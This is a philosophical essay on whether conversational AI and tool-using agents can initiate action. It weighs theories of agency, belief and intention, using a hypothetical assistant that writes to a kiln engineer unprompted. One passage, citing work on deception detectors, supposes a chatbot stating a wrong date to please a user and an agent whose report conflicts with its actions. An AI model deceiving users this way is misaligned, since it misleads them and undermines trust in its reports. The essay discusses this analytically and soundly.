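# Can artificial systems initiate action? Agency in conversational AI and networked technologies

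## What it means to start an action

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and an action is something an agent does rather than something that merely happens to it or inside it. Many philosophers add that the agent must start the action. They developed these ideas mainly for humans, and later for animals. Software now answers letters and trades shares while its owner does other things, and people describe it in the same terms, saying that the assistant wrote to the supplier or the program sold the stock. Whether these words mean the same thing when applied to a machine depends partly on what it means to start an action, which philosophers disagree about, and partly on what causes the software to run, which is an engineering question.

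### Doing and happening

A woman's arm can go up without her raising it, for instance because someone tickles her in her sleep. Ludwig Wittgenstein posed the problem in its best-known form when he asked what is left over if one subtracts the arm's going up from her raising it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, early modern philosophers such as Descartes and Hobbes answered that a desire or an act of will comes first and produces the movement. Many present-day philosophers say that an intention does this. Others question the subtraction itself because they doubt that an action is a movement plus some further ingredient.

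In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong compares a hand that its owner raises in greeting with a hand that rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain. The two movements might look identical on film. Wong applies the same distinction to thinking. Someone may reason her way to a solution, or it may simply come to her while her mind wanders. The mental example is more useful for language models, which have no bodies, and Wong sees no reason in principle why an artificial system would need a body it can move before it could have mental agency.

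Wong then separates two questions that philosophers usually run together. The problem of action is whether a given behaviour is something the system does or something that happens to it. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. If it cannot, none of its behaviour is action, so agenthood has to come first. Philosophers rarely noticed this because they wrote about healthy adults, whose status as agents nobody doubts. They cannot assume that an infant or a chatbot is an agent. Something like an active/passive contrast is easy to find inside a machine, where one output comes from a learned process and another from a glitch in a circuit. Wong argues that this contrast does not show that the learned output is active in any substantial sense. The order of the two questions is not perfectly strict, though, because deciding whether a system is an agent requires some idea of what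 its actions would be.

There are two common ways to decide whether a system is an agent. One is to look inside it for the kind of organisation that known agents have, such as a faculty of reason or a central nervous system. The other is to ask whether its behaviour makes sense only as the behaviour of an agent. Wong argues that the first method tends to exclude anything built differently from us, while the second includes too much, since people readily see agents even in geometric shapes moving on a screen. Wong therefore wants both kinds of evidence, and adds that we would surely withdraw a judgement based on behaviour if we later found nothing inside the system that could support it.

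### Accounts of initiation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, philosophers widely agree that agency involves the agent initiating the action, but they disagree about what initiation is. Three accounts dominate the debate.

The most widely held account of action is the standard theory, which goes back to a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. On this theory, a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. For Davidson, those states were a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire would give him a reason to go, but he went for the haircut. Davidson argued that this is because the desire for a haircut caused the trip and the desire for soda did not.

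Later defenders of the theory gave intentions a role of their own. Michael Bratman pointed out that a person may want clean teeth and know that this takes a dentist, yet stay at home until she forms the intention to go. Unlike a desire, an intention settles what she will do. On either version of the theory, an agent starts an action when her own mental states cause it, and nothing more is needed. This is much of the theory's appeal, since it fits agency into a world where events cause other events. Whether a language model has beliefs, desires or intentions that could cause actions in this way is a separate dispute.

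The standard objection is that a desire and a belief can cause a movement in the wrong way. Davidson himself imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack. His desire and belief have caused the very movement that would satisfy the desire, but he has not let go on purpose or performed any action at all.

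Defenders of the theory have proposed several repairs. One requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who lets go on purpose would move his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, but the unnerved climber would not. Another repair requires the desire to keep guiding the movement after starting it. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify the right kind of causation, and no repair has become standard. The same problem applies to machines, so finding the right internal state just before the right output is not enough to show that the system performed an action.

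Agent causation is the view that the agent herself, and not only events within her, causes the action. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, argued for it using a dilemma about a man who shoots another. If earlier events caused the shot, even if they were the man's own beliefs and desires, he could not have done otherwise. If nothing caused the shot, nobody was responsible for it. Chisholm concluded that the man himself must have caused at least one of the events involved.

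He illustrated this with a line from Aristotle about a man who moves a stone with a staff. The staff moves the stone, the hand moves the staff, muscles move the hand, and events in the brain move the muscles. Somewhere in that series, presumably in the brain, the man causes an event that no other event causes. On this view, each of us is "a prime mover unmoved" when we act, because we cause events and nothing causes us to cause them.

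Chisholm saw that it is hard to say how a man's causing a brain event differs from the same event just happening, since by hypothesis nothing else took place in the man that could mark the difference. He replied that the difference is precisely that the man caused it, and that causation between events is no clearer. It is just as hard to say what "the flood caused the break" adds to "there was a flood and then the dam broke". This reply has some force against the charge that causation by a person is especially obscure. It is weaker against an objection about timing that C. D. Broad had made in 1952. A man exists before, during and after his deed, so his existence alone cannot explain why the deed came at one moment and not ten minutes later.

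The third account appeals to uncaused acts of will, or volitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* sets out the views of its best-known defenders, Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann. Part of the motive is a worry about luck. On this view, if earlier events cause an act, it was never up to the agent whether it occurred. If those events caused it only with some probability, chance would decide instead of the agent. A volition therefore needs no cause, and it counts as an act because of its own character. For Ginet, that character is the agent's feeling as if she were directly making the thing happen. For McCann, it is an irreducible spontaneity, together with the fact that the agent means to do what she does in doing it.

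Critics object that this leaves out control. Someone might stimulate a person's brain directly and produce an event with the feeling Ginet describes, even though the person had no desire or intention to do anything. It would be odd to call that event her act. McCann can answer that the event lacks true spontaneity, but he offers no analysis of spontaneity, so the answer mostly restates his position. Ginet's version is also hard to apply to machines, because it distinguishes actions by a feeling and nobody knows how to establish that a computer has one.

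Several defenders of agent causation and of volitions also hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and without prior intent. This claim bears directly on machines that seem to act unprompted. For example, someone out for a walk might turn left at a fork with no reason to prefer left and no plan to turn either way. On this view, reasons may influence what people do, even decisively, but the power to start an action is separate from that influence. A supporter of the standard theory will look for a desire that the walker failed to notice. Davidson allowed for such desires. He thought that a cook who absent-mindedly adds spice to a stew still does it to improve the taste, provided that the cook would have reasoned that way if aware of his own attitudes. Experiments on human self-initiated movement have also figured in this dispute but have not settled it.

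Spontaneity in this sense is different from randomness. Chisholm insisted, as did his opponents, that an event without a cause is not anyone's action. Engineers can make a machine unpredictable with a few lines of code, but nobody in the debate would accept unpredictability alone as a power to initiate action.

Intentional agency may not require initiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* records Kieran Setiya's argument that guidance, meaning control over an act while it is under way, can be enough. Harry Frankfurt had already described a case of guidance without initiation in 1978, which Carter retells in an essay on Frankfurt's view. A car coasts downhill under gravity alone, and the driver never touches the controls because he likes its speed and direction. He did nothing to produce the motion, yet Frankfurt held that he guides it because he is ready and able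 to intervene. By contrast, a person does not guide the widening of their pupils when the light fades, even though the widening serves a purpose and adjusts to circumstances. For Frankfurt, then, a process can correct itself without the whole agent being in control of it.

### Simpler and richer agents

All these accounts start from adults who do things on purpose. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) argues that this starting point makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. At a symposium held by the research consortium IVADO in May 2026, the New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo suggested distinguishing three levels instead of asking a single yes-or-no question. Facal (2026) summarises his proposal in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*.

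Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. A bacterium swimming towards food is a plausible case, though some theorists also require a minimal agent to maintain its own existence as living things do. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent can represent how the world is and pursue the outcome it prefers. Rational agency adds reflection, which is the ability to examine one's own beliefs and desires and revise them when one finds reasons to. For example, someone might notice that she is holding a grudge and decide that it is unfounded.

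The levels matter for initiation because the standard account, on which intentions cause actions, does not apply at the lowest one. A bacterium has no intentions, so if it starts anything, it does so only in a weaker sense, perhaps that its behaviour changes because it regulates how it interacts with its surroundings and not because a current carries it along. The claim that a machine "initiates" its behaviour may therefore be modest or very ambitious, depending on the level the speaker has in mind. Sebo advised asking which capacities matter for the question at hand, and not holding machines to a stricter standard than people, who also owe much of what they are to biology and upbringing.

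### What sets the machines going

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training on text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A surrounding program picks a token, usually with the help of a random number, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. The cycle ends when the program picks a token that marks the end of the text, or when the text reaches a set length. Between requests this procedure does not run. The model is then a stored file of numbers and is not watching for input the way a cat watches a mousehole.

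A conversational system is a language model that other software has set up to exchange messages with people. When a user sends a message, the software gives the model the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and the model computes a reply token by token. As Wong notes, earlier prompts and replies form a continuous context that can shape each new answer. The system then stops until the next message. So a person ordinarily sets off every reply, even though a message such as "Tell me a story" may determine very little of what the reply contains.

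"AI agent" is the industry's name for a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are other programs it can call, such as a web search or a mail program. In outline, the controlling software gives the model a task and a description of the available tools. If the model's output names a tool and specifies how to use it, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next output, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps or cost. A single request may lead to hundreds of rounds without human involvement.

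Calling a system an "agent" does not settle the philosophical question of whether it can initiate action. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions. Wong complains that the textbook never defends this premise. At the IVADO symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said that computer scientists usually understand AI agents as systems that carry out goal-directed tasks with external tools, reasoning processes and real-time information. He granted that such systems interact and adapt, but argued that they lack self-direction because their goals still come from outside.

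The loop can start without a person present. A scheduling program can start it every morning, and so can an outside event, such as a letter arriving, a price falling below some level, or a sensor detecting smoke. If one of the tools sets timers, the model's output today can trigger its next run tomorrow. Programs on a network can also trigger one another. One AI agent sends a message that starts a second agent's loop, and the second agent posts a result that starts a third, which may send a message back to the first. Tracing such a sequence back eventually leads to a human action, even if it is only installing the software. But that action may have happened months earlier, and the person who took it may have had nothing like the outcome in mind.

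### A letter at 07:00

Suppose a potter uses an AI agent that can read her mail, search the web and send letters in her name. Weeks ago she gave it a standing instruction to go through her mail each morning and help keep the workshop running, and she set a timer for 07:00. One night a supplier writes that a part for her broken kiln is no longer in production. At 07:00 the timer starts the loop. The model reads the supplier's letter, searches the web and finds the page of a retired engineer who restores kilns of that make. It then writes a letter asking whether he has the part to spare, and the letter goes out at 07:04. The potter is asleep and has never heard of the engineer, and nobody has asked the agent to write to anyone.

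The question "Who started this?" covers at least four questions. The four-part division below is this report's own way of organizing the evidence and is not based on an established theory.

The trigger is the event that sets a system running on a given occasion, in this case the timer going off. That event can be traced back to the potter who set the timer, but her doing so explains only why something happened at seven. The timer would have started the loop even if the mailbox had been empty that morning.

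Selection of the act is whatever settles that the system does this act rather than another it could have done. Instead of writing the letter, the assistant could have listed the new mail, left the potter a note about the kiln or stopped without writing anything. Neither the timer nor her instruction settled which of these it did, though the instruction may have ruled out stopping. The model's computation on that morning's mail settled it, so "the assistant" is the natural answer here, but an incomplete one. Whoever gave the assistant access to outgoing mail made the letter possible. The random numbers used in picking tokens may also have affected the outcome, in which case a second run on the same mail might have produced a note to the potter instead. To the extent that chance settled the matter, a follower of Chisholm would say that nobody selected the act.

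The origin of the goal is the source of the aim the act serves. The letter was meant to find a spare part, which would help keep the workshop running. The potter supplied the broader aim of keeping the workshop running, but her instruction did not mention finding a part. The model arrived at that narrower aim from the supplier's letter, and the developer's training presumably made it likely to treat bad news as a problem to solve. Cossette-Lefebvre's conclusion that such goals come from outside fits the broad aim well but the narrow one less well. An employee who writes the same letter for the potter is in a similar position, since she did not invent the aim of keeping the workshop running either.

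For those four minutes, only the system guided what it did. If the engineer's address had been dead, the mail program would have returned an error, and the model might have tried another address in its next output. The system could therefore correct itself while acting, as the unnerved climber could not, though the widening pupil shows that self-correction alone does not meet Frankfurt's standard for action. The potter could in principle have stopped the letter, but she was asleep and could not intervene, unlike the driver of the coasting car.

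The answers can vary independently, as small changes to the story bring out.

| Change to the story | Question affected | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| The potter gets up early and starts the assistant herself | Trigger | The potter |
| Her instruction includes a rule: write to any kiln restorer you can find when a part is unavailable | Selection of the act | The potter's rule |
| She never gave an instruction, and the assistant runs on the manufacturer's default text about keeping the workshop running | Origin of the goal | The manufacturer |
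| The mail program holds every letter until she has read and approved it | Guidance | The potter, at least at the point of sending |

The trigger is the least informative of the four, though people who argue about whether machines start things often have it in mind. A person can initiate an act, in any of the senses philosophers have proposed, even when something external triggers it. If an alarm clock wakes a man and he gets up and writes a letter of resignation, nobody credits the clock with the resignation. For the same reason, the fact that a language model never runs without input does not show that it can only respond, as critics sometimes conclude it does. Nor is starting unasked evidence of initiation, since a garden sprinkler can come on at seven with nobody near it.

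Two people who know every technical detail of what happened between 07:00 and 07:04 can still disagree about who started it, because accounts of initiation focus on different things. On the standard theory, what matters is how the act was selected, and in particular whether beliefs, desires or intentions brought it about. Believers in agent causation also look at selection, but they require the system itself to be a cause, over and above the events inside it, and no inspection of the assistant's computations could plainly reveal such a cause. Setiya and Frankfurt would look first at guidance. Cossette-Lefebvre's requirement of self-direction concerns where the goal came from.

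## Arguments from belief, desire and intention

On the standard theory, the potter's assistant started the letter to the engineer only if it wanted something, believed that writing would help to get it, and wrote for that reason. The same test applies to ordinary chat, where people ask questions because they want to know something and think the other person may know it. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) asks whether a chatbot's replies have reasons of this kind behind them. The fact that a mechanism produces the replies does not settle the question, since, as Frankish notes, neural mechanisms produce human speech too.

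### What intentional action requires

Davidson held that the belief and desire behind an act both cause it and justify it, in the thin sense of showing what made it worth doing from the agent's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* compares the pair to the premises of an argument. One premise gives the goal (the kiln needs a part), the other gives a way of reaching it (this engineer may have one), and the act follows from the two together. A system must therefore be able to combine what it wants with what it takes to be true, not merely have a state that pushes it towards an output.

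Davidson also thought that only creatures with language could have such attitudes. When he argued for this in 1982, the condition excluded every animal except humans. Language models now produce fluent text in dozens of languages, so anyone who wants to exclude them needs either a different condition or a demanding account of what having a language requires.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the agent replies, "I didn't know I was doing that." Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency* gives the example of a man sketching a robot. If someone asks why he is moving his pencil, he can answer that he is drawing a robot, and if they ask why he is doing that, he can say that he wants to express his enthusiasm for the subject. He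 knows all this without watching his hand. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. An agent knows what she is doing and why without observing herself, but she would have to observe a stranger to know the same about him.

A chatbot can answer "Why?" fluently, but it matters where the answer comes from. Suppose the potter asks her assistant at breakfast why it wrote to the engineer. The model computes its answer from a record of the morning's run, which is now part of its input. If someone gave it the record of another program's run, labelled as its own, it might well produce an equally good answer. In that case its explanation resembles an observer's knowledge more than an agent's. People misreport their reasons too, but they do not normally have to work them out from a record. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models have any more direct access to what produced their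 outputs.

Zhang and Varshney think no such finding would help. They hold that giving reasons is something conscious beings do with one another, each able to challenge the other's reasons, and that an AI system can only simulate it. They assume that AI systems lack consciousness, so their argument will not persuade anyone who regards that as an open question.

For Bratman, an intention is also a commitment. It persists after the moment of deciding, raises further problems to solve, and rules out options that conflict with it. Someone who intends to see the dentist on Tuesday does not reconsider every hour. She works out how to get there and turns down a lunch that would clash. A bare chatbot has little that could play this role, because its weights, the numbers fixed by training, normally stay the same throughout a conversation, and anything carried from one reply to the next is carried in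 the text. A written plan can partly fill the gap. If the potter's assistant notes that it will ask the engineer before pricing new kilns, that note becomes part of the input at later steps and can keep the assistant from searching kiln catalogues. It is less clear whether the note is an intention or only a reminder, which would require someone to remind.

### The case that some systems qualify

The shortest argument that a chatbot has beliefs and desires starts from interpretationism, a view related to Dennett's intentional stance. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes the first premise from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who have asked what ChatGPT wants. It is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The second premise is that one can predict ChatGPT's actions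 this way. For example, someone who supposes that ChatGPT wants to be helpful and believes that Paris is the capital of France can predict many of its replies about France without knowing anything about its weights. If both premises are true, ChatGPT has that desire and that belief.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, support interpretationism with a puzzle about names. They first defend the view that language models are like photocopiers, which pass on human content and add none. This view can explain how even a new sentence inherits its meaning from the human text behind it. It has more trouble explaining the meaning of a new name that a model coins for a new thing, because no human has used the name for that thing before. A system with beliefs, desires and intentions could have introduced the name itself. They stress that interpretationism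 requires little for a system to have attitudes. Very simple creatures might have them, and the view implies nothing about consciousness or intelligence.

It is harder to say what a given system wants. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) measures agency along five dimensions. Dung writes that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex foundation model, one with only general training on text, is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Further training changes this. A company may train the model to refuse to draft a forged prescription, even where complying would be the most likely continuation in ordinary web text. The goal of helping within limits then predicts the model's replies better than the goal of predicting text.

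*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a harder problem. An observer who watches a dog near unattended food can infer what the dog believes, because there is little doubt about what it wants. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and many combinations of the two fit the same replies. A chatbot that gives a wrong date may believe the date and want to be truthful, or it may have the right date stored but want to please a user who has just suggested the wrong one. Conversation offers few ways to tell, because a chatbot's only actions are its replies. A man who insists that the ice is safe but walks round the pond has shown what he really thinks. Tools make a similar comparison possible for AI agents. If an agent reports that a supplier is reliable and then places the order elsewhere, an observer can compare what it said with what it did.

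*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to achieve or as rankings of such states. It finds good reasons to credit many AI systems with both on these definitions. However, it acknowledges that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or differently worded prompts, which would count against its having genuine beliefs.

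According to the *Agency* entry, most defenders of the standard theory are realists about mental states. For them, successful prediction is not enough, and a system has a belief only if it contains the right kind of internal state with the right content. In *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) try to show that language models meet this requirement. They consider several theories of what makes an inner state represent something, for example that it carries information about the thing, mirrors its structure, or has the function of tracking it. Drawing on research into the computations inside trained models, they argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each theory. But beliefs and desires must also dispose a system to act in stable ways, and they judged the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

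Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that the case for beliefs and desires is stronger for what they call language agents. In these systems, a program stores observations, goals and plans as sentences and feeds the relevant ones back to a language model. Their best-known example is a simulated town in which a language model ran all the characters. Researchers gave one character the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and over the following simulated days the characters passed on invitations and some attended. The argument starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Beliefs change with what a creature perceives, and together with desires they produce action. The stored sentences play these roles in a language agent, so they conclude that it has beliefs and desires.

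A functionalist will probably accept the first step, so the second needs closer examination. A stored sentence can affect behaviour only when the model processes it, and the model may not process it the way a reasoner uses a premise. Because the sentences are in plain English, anyone can read "I want to hold a party" in the file and see how it would justify sending invitations. This makes the system look more like a reasoner than the evidence supports. Davidson also requires that the desire cause the invitations, and that needs separate evidence.

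Dung requires more. An intentional agent acts for reasons, and this takes fairly demanding beliefs. A system must be able to combine its information with different motives. For instance, it should be able to use the information that the engineer has retired both to find a spare part and to choose a time to telephone. Its beliefs must also have some internal structure, with elements that stand for objects and properties, and must change with new evidence. Finally, the system must be able to consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung proposes that these conditions are together sufficient for intentional agency but leaves open whether all of them are necessary.

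Dung does not claim that today's chatbots meet these conditions. He thinks the machines most likely to have the required beliefs are certain reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from rewards and represent the consequences of their actions. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that such systems already act for reasons, because they represent facts that favour an action given their goals. Dung objects that by this standard the brain's unconscious calculations about how to move a hand might also count as intentional action. His account allows that machines could act intentionally, but no present chatbot qualifies merely because its behaviour is easy to predict in mental terms.

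### Hattiangadi on likeness and intention

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argues that behaving like an agent does not show that a system has the capacities that make agency possible. According to Facal, she told the IVADO symposium that large language models reproduce statistical patterns in linguistic data and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. She thought that people treating AI systems as agents was a more immediate danger than the systems becoming agents.

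Behaviour is also our main evidence about one another, but other people have brains like ours, which gives us a reason to think that similar behaviour has similar causes. We know that the causes of a language model's behaviour differ in at least some respects, so Hattiangadi needs to show that the differences matter. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) supplies the detail, arguing that words mean something on a given occasion only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions. On this account, a speaker need not consciously decide on every word, because an intention can be implicit, consisting in the fact that her thought explains what she says.

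Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case concerns how models encode text. Software cuts the text into tokens by how often strings of characters occur, not by what they mean, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. At the model's first step, the string "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that even if this vector caused the output "a bat is stuck in the window", it could not settle which kind of bat was meant. But their conclusion applies only to that first step, because later layers mix in information from the surrounding text, and the vector at "bat" in a passage about caves then differs from the one in a passage about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still point out that the same architecture can process proteins or brain scans, and that nothing in the vectors indicates to the system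 that the vectors encode language.

They also argue that because developers train language models from start to finish to predict tokens, any intentions the models have must be intentions to predict tokens. But a process can select for one thing and produce something that aims at another. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, yet someone making soup intends to make soup, not to leave descendants. Training for prediction could in principle produce states that concern trains or kilns, because such states improve the predictions. Researchers would have to look inside the models to find out whether it has.

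Their contrast between a speaker and a model is harder to answer. Suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She recalls that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue stops near the university, and says so because she wants to answer sincerely. She could phrase this in many ways, but every phrasing she considers gives the same information. The model picks each token partly at random from candidates that need not share a message. Each pick affects the next, so an unlucky early pick can lead to a different or contradictory answer.

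The model's use of random numbers is not enough to support the objection, because Sita's wording might be random too, provided that what she means to convey stays fixed. The argument can therefore be partly tested by asking the model the same question many times. If a hundred runs produce a hundred wordings of one answer, the model resembles Sita on that question at least. If they produce six incompatible routes, it is hard to say which one the model intended to recommend.

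Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have defended language models on a different point, whether their words refer to anything. They imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something false about Peano. She can refer to him because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. Perhaps language models pick up the reference of words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that any such intention must be very slight, and admit that they see no clear argument either way on whether a model can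 have one.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that language models produce meaningful words, this does not show that producing them is an action. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a similar argument by Grindrod, who holds that the models' outputs are about things in the world because the models exploit a mapping between their inner states and those things. Grindrod's argument would leave open whether the models exploit this mapping intentionally.

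### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for anything. In Keshet's view, responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. This capacity distinguishes a person who deliberately deceives someone from a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own, which Keshet takes to amount to the kind of free will that matters for responsibility. Keshet argues that systems built on the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, have neither.

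Intentionality in this sense means being about something. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about the yard and means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C seems to be about something only because people built the thermometer and read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and classes the intentionality of language models' outputs as derived too.

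Longin's *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already applied a similar distinction to Davidson's theory. He argued that reasons from outside a system do not cause its behaviour in the way an agent's own reasons do, and that no AI system at the time had reasons of its own. He still left the question open, because he thought a theory that excludes every machine also fits poorly with children and with the many things adults do automatically.

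Dennett replied to arguments of this kind that human intentionality is also derived. Natural selection built our brains to track food and danger, much as engineers build a thermometer to track temperature. If our thoughts are nevertheless really about things, being designed cannot by itself rule this out for a machine. Keshet cannot answer that the machine is merely physical, because he allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. He relies instead on John Searle's argument that following rules for symbols does not produce understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire meanings of their own. For models that also take in images or sound, he cites studies in which the models rely mainly on text and neglect the other input. These studies are evidence about how well particular systems connect words to the world, which could change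 as systems do, and they do not show that no transformer could have thoughts about anything.

Keshet's title refers to the argument that randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author. Chisholm and his opponents would all agree with this. The argument responds to the fact that a model may give different replies to the same prompt, which can look like choosing among alternatives.

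But this point does not count against machines in particular. Engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, so that the input and the weights completely determine the reply. A critic could then object that the system could not have done otherwise. Chisholm raised the same dilemma about human action, so if determinism and randomness each disqualify machines, they must also disqualify people. Keshet accepts that free will does not depend on indeterminism. On his account, it requires that agents respond to reasons and own what they do. The argument therefore depends on the claims that language models do not respond to reasons and do not own their outputs.

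Keshet supports the first claim by saying that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour. But a process can be statistical under one description and a response to reasons under another. Zhang and Varshney, who are sceptical of machine agency, observe that when we ask why a person did something, we do not want a description of her neurons. Such a description would contain no reasons either. If the assistant would not have written to the engineer had the supplier still stocked the part, then its behaviour depended on a fact that counted in favour of writing. Keshet answers that the system must recognise the fact as a reason. This is close to Dung's demand for reflection, and much habitual human action meets this standard only afterwards, if someone asks.

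Keshet also describes training as predicting the next token of human text, with the model never continuing from its own output. This is accurate for the first stage of training. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the procedure strengthens whatever produced the better ones. Describing training as pure imitation is therefore out of date, though this does not show that a model owns its answers.

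As evidence for the second claim, Keshet points out that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. In an older debate about humans, David Velleman argued that a person can disown the desire that moves him, and that the standard theory then leaves out the agent himself. Alfred Mele replied that such a person still acts, though in a defective way. The standard theory is an account of intentional action, not of self-control or wholehearted commitment. If Mele is right, a system that owned none of its actions could still act intentionally. Even if Keshet is correct that nobody should blame the assistant for the letter, the assistant might still have started it.

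In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) treats commitment as a position in a social practice rather than a mental state. Others in the practice can challenge what the holder of that position says, impose sanctions and withdraw the holder's standing. Neither a system's behaviour nor evidence that it reports accurately on its internal states could prove that it holds such a position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give one to a machine. On this account, whether the assistant committed itself to anything depends on how people treat it, so inspecting the machine could not answer the question. For the same reason, the account does little to explain what in the machine produced the letter.

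### When a plan causes the wrong thing

An AI agent's log often contains a sentence such as "I will write to the engineer and ask about the part", followed by the tool call that sends the letter. The call might not be the execution of an intention, although it looks like one. In Davidson's example, the thought of letting go unnerves a climber so much that his hands go slack, so he lets go unintentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains, because the right mental state produces the right movement in the wrong way.

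The planning sentence might not cause the tool call. The supplier's message could have made both likely, just as falling air pressure first moves a barometer's needle and then brings a storm, without the needle causing the storm.

Or the sentence might cause the call in a deviant way. Suppose training has left the model with a tendency to fill in the mail form whenever an address appears in its recent text. The plan mentions the engineer's address, which triggers the tendency, and the letter goes out. The plan has caused the act it describes, but a plan that ended "on no account write to this address" would have caused it too. The assistant would then be in the climber's position, and the sending of the letter would be something that happened in it.

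Philosophers can only imagine what the climber would have done on a sticky rope, but an experimenter can restore an AI agent's run to 07:03, change one sentence of the plan and let the run continue. If the assistant leaves the potter a note when that is the plan, and waits when the plan is to wait, then its behaviour depends on the plan's content and not merely on some of its words. The experimenter can also test whether the plan keeps guiding the run, for instance by inserting a message that the supplier has found the part after all and checking whether the assistant drops the letter. These tests correspond to the two repairs that defenders of the standard theory have proposed, sensitivity to circumstances and continued guidance.

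In another kind of deviant case, the agent does act but reaches the goal by luck. The *Agency* entry retells Chisholm's story of a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Unlike the climber, the nephew does several things on purpose, such as driving the car, but he does not kill his uncle intentionally. Similarly, the assistant could mistype the engineer's address and reach a stranger who happened to have the part in his shed. It would then have obtained the part by luck rather than because its plan worked, but it would still have sent the letter.

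A plan that passes all these tests is still only a text. A recipe can govern every movement a cook makes, but the intention to make dinner belongs to the cook. In the assistant's case, it is not obvious what corresponds to the cook.

### Which thing would have the intentions?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, the system and the environment as possible units of analysis. The choice matters because a belief or desire may seem to belong to one unit but not another.

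The most familiar candidate is the model, the stored file of weights. Identical copies of it may serve thousands of people at once, haggling for a buyer in one conversation and for a seller in another. It would be odd to say the weights want the price to be both low and high. One could say they have a more general disposition to take the side of whoever is giving instructions, as a barrister does. But the file does nothing unless someone runs it, and it contains no information about the potter's kiln, so any desire to mend that kiln must belong to something else.

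The running instance, meaning the computation that handles one conversation or task, is a better candidate because it processed the supplier's message and produced the letter. But its boundaries are hard to draw, since a provider can handle successive messages on different computers, or replace the weights overnight while keeping the assistant's notes. Suppose the assistant writes on Monday that it will chase the engineer on Thursday, and the provider installs a new model on Wednesday. The commitment that Bratman describes survives in the notes, but the causation that Davidson requires happens in a computation that did not exist on Monday. In a person, the same brain normally holds the commitment and causes the action, so philosophers of action have seldom had to say which matters more.

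Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it. A chatbot that takes the first role can answer every question consistently and finally reveal an object that fits. But if the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may reveal a different object that fits just as well. Unlike a person, who would have settled on an object at the start, the chatbot had only narrowed the range of characters it could still be playing. By Bratman's standard, it never intended to stick to an object. The result depends on the set-up, since first writing an object's name in a hidden note could keep the chatbot to that object.

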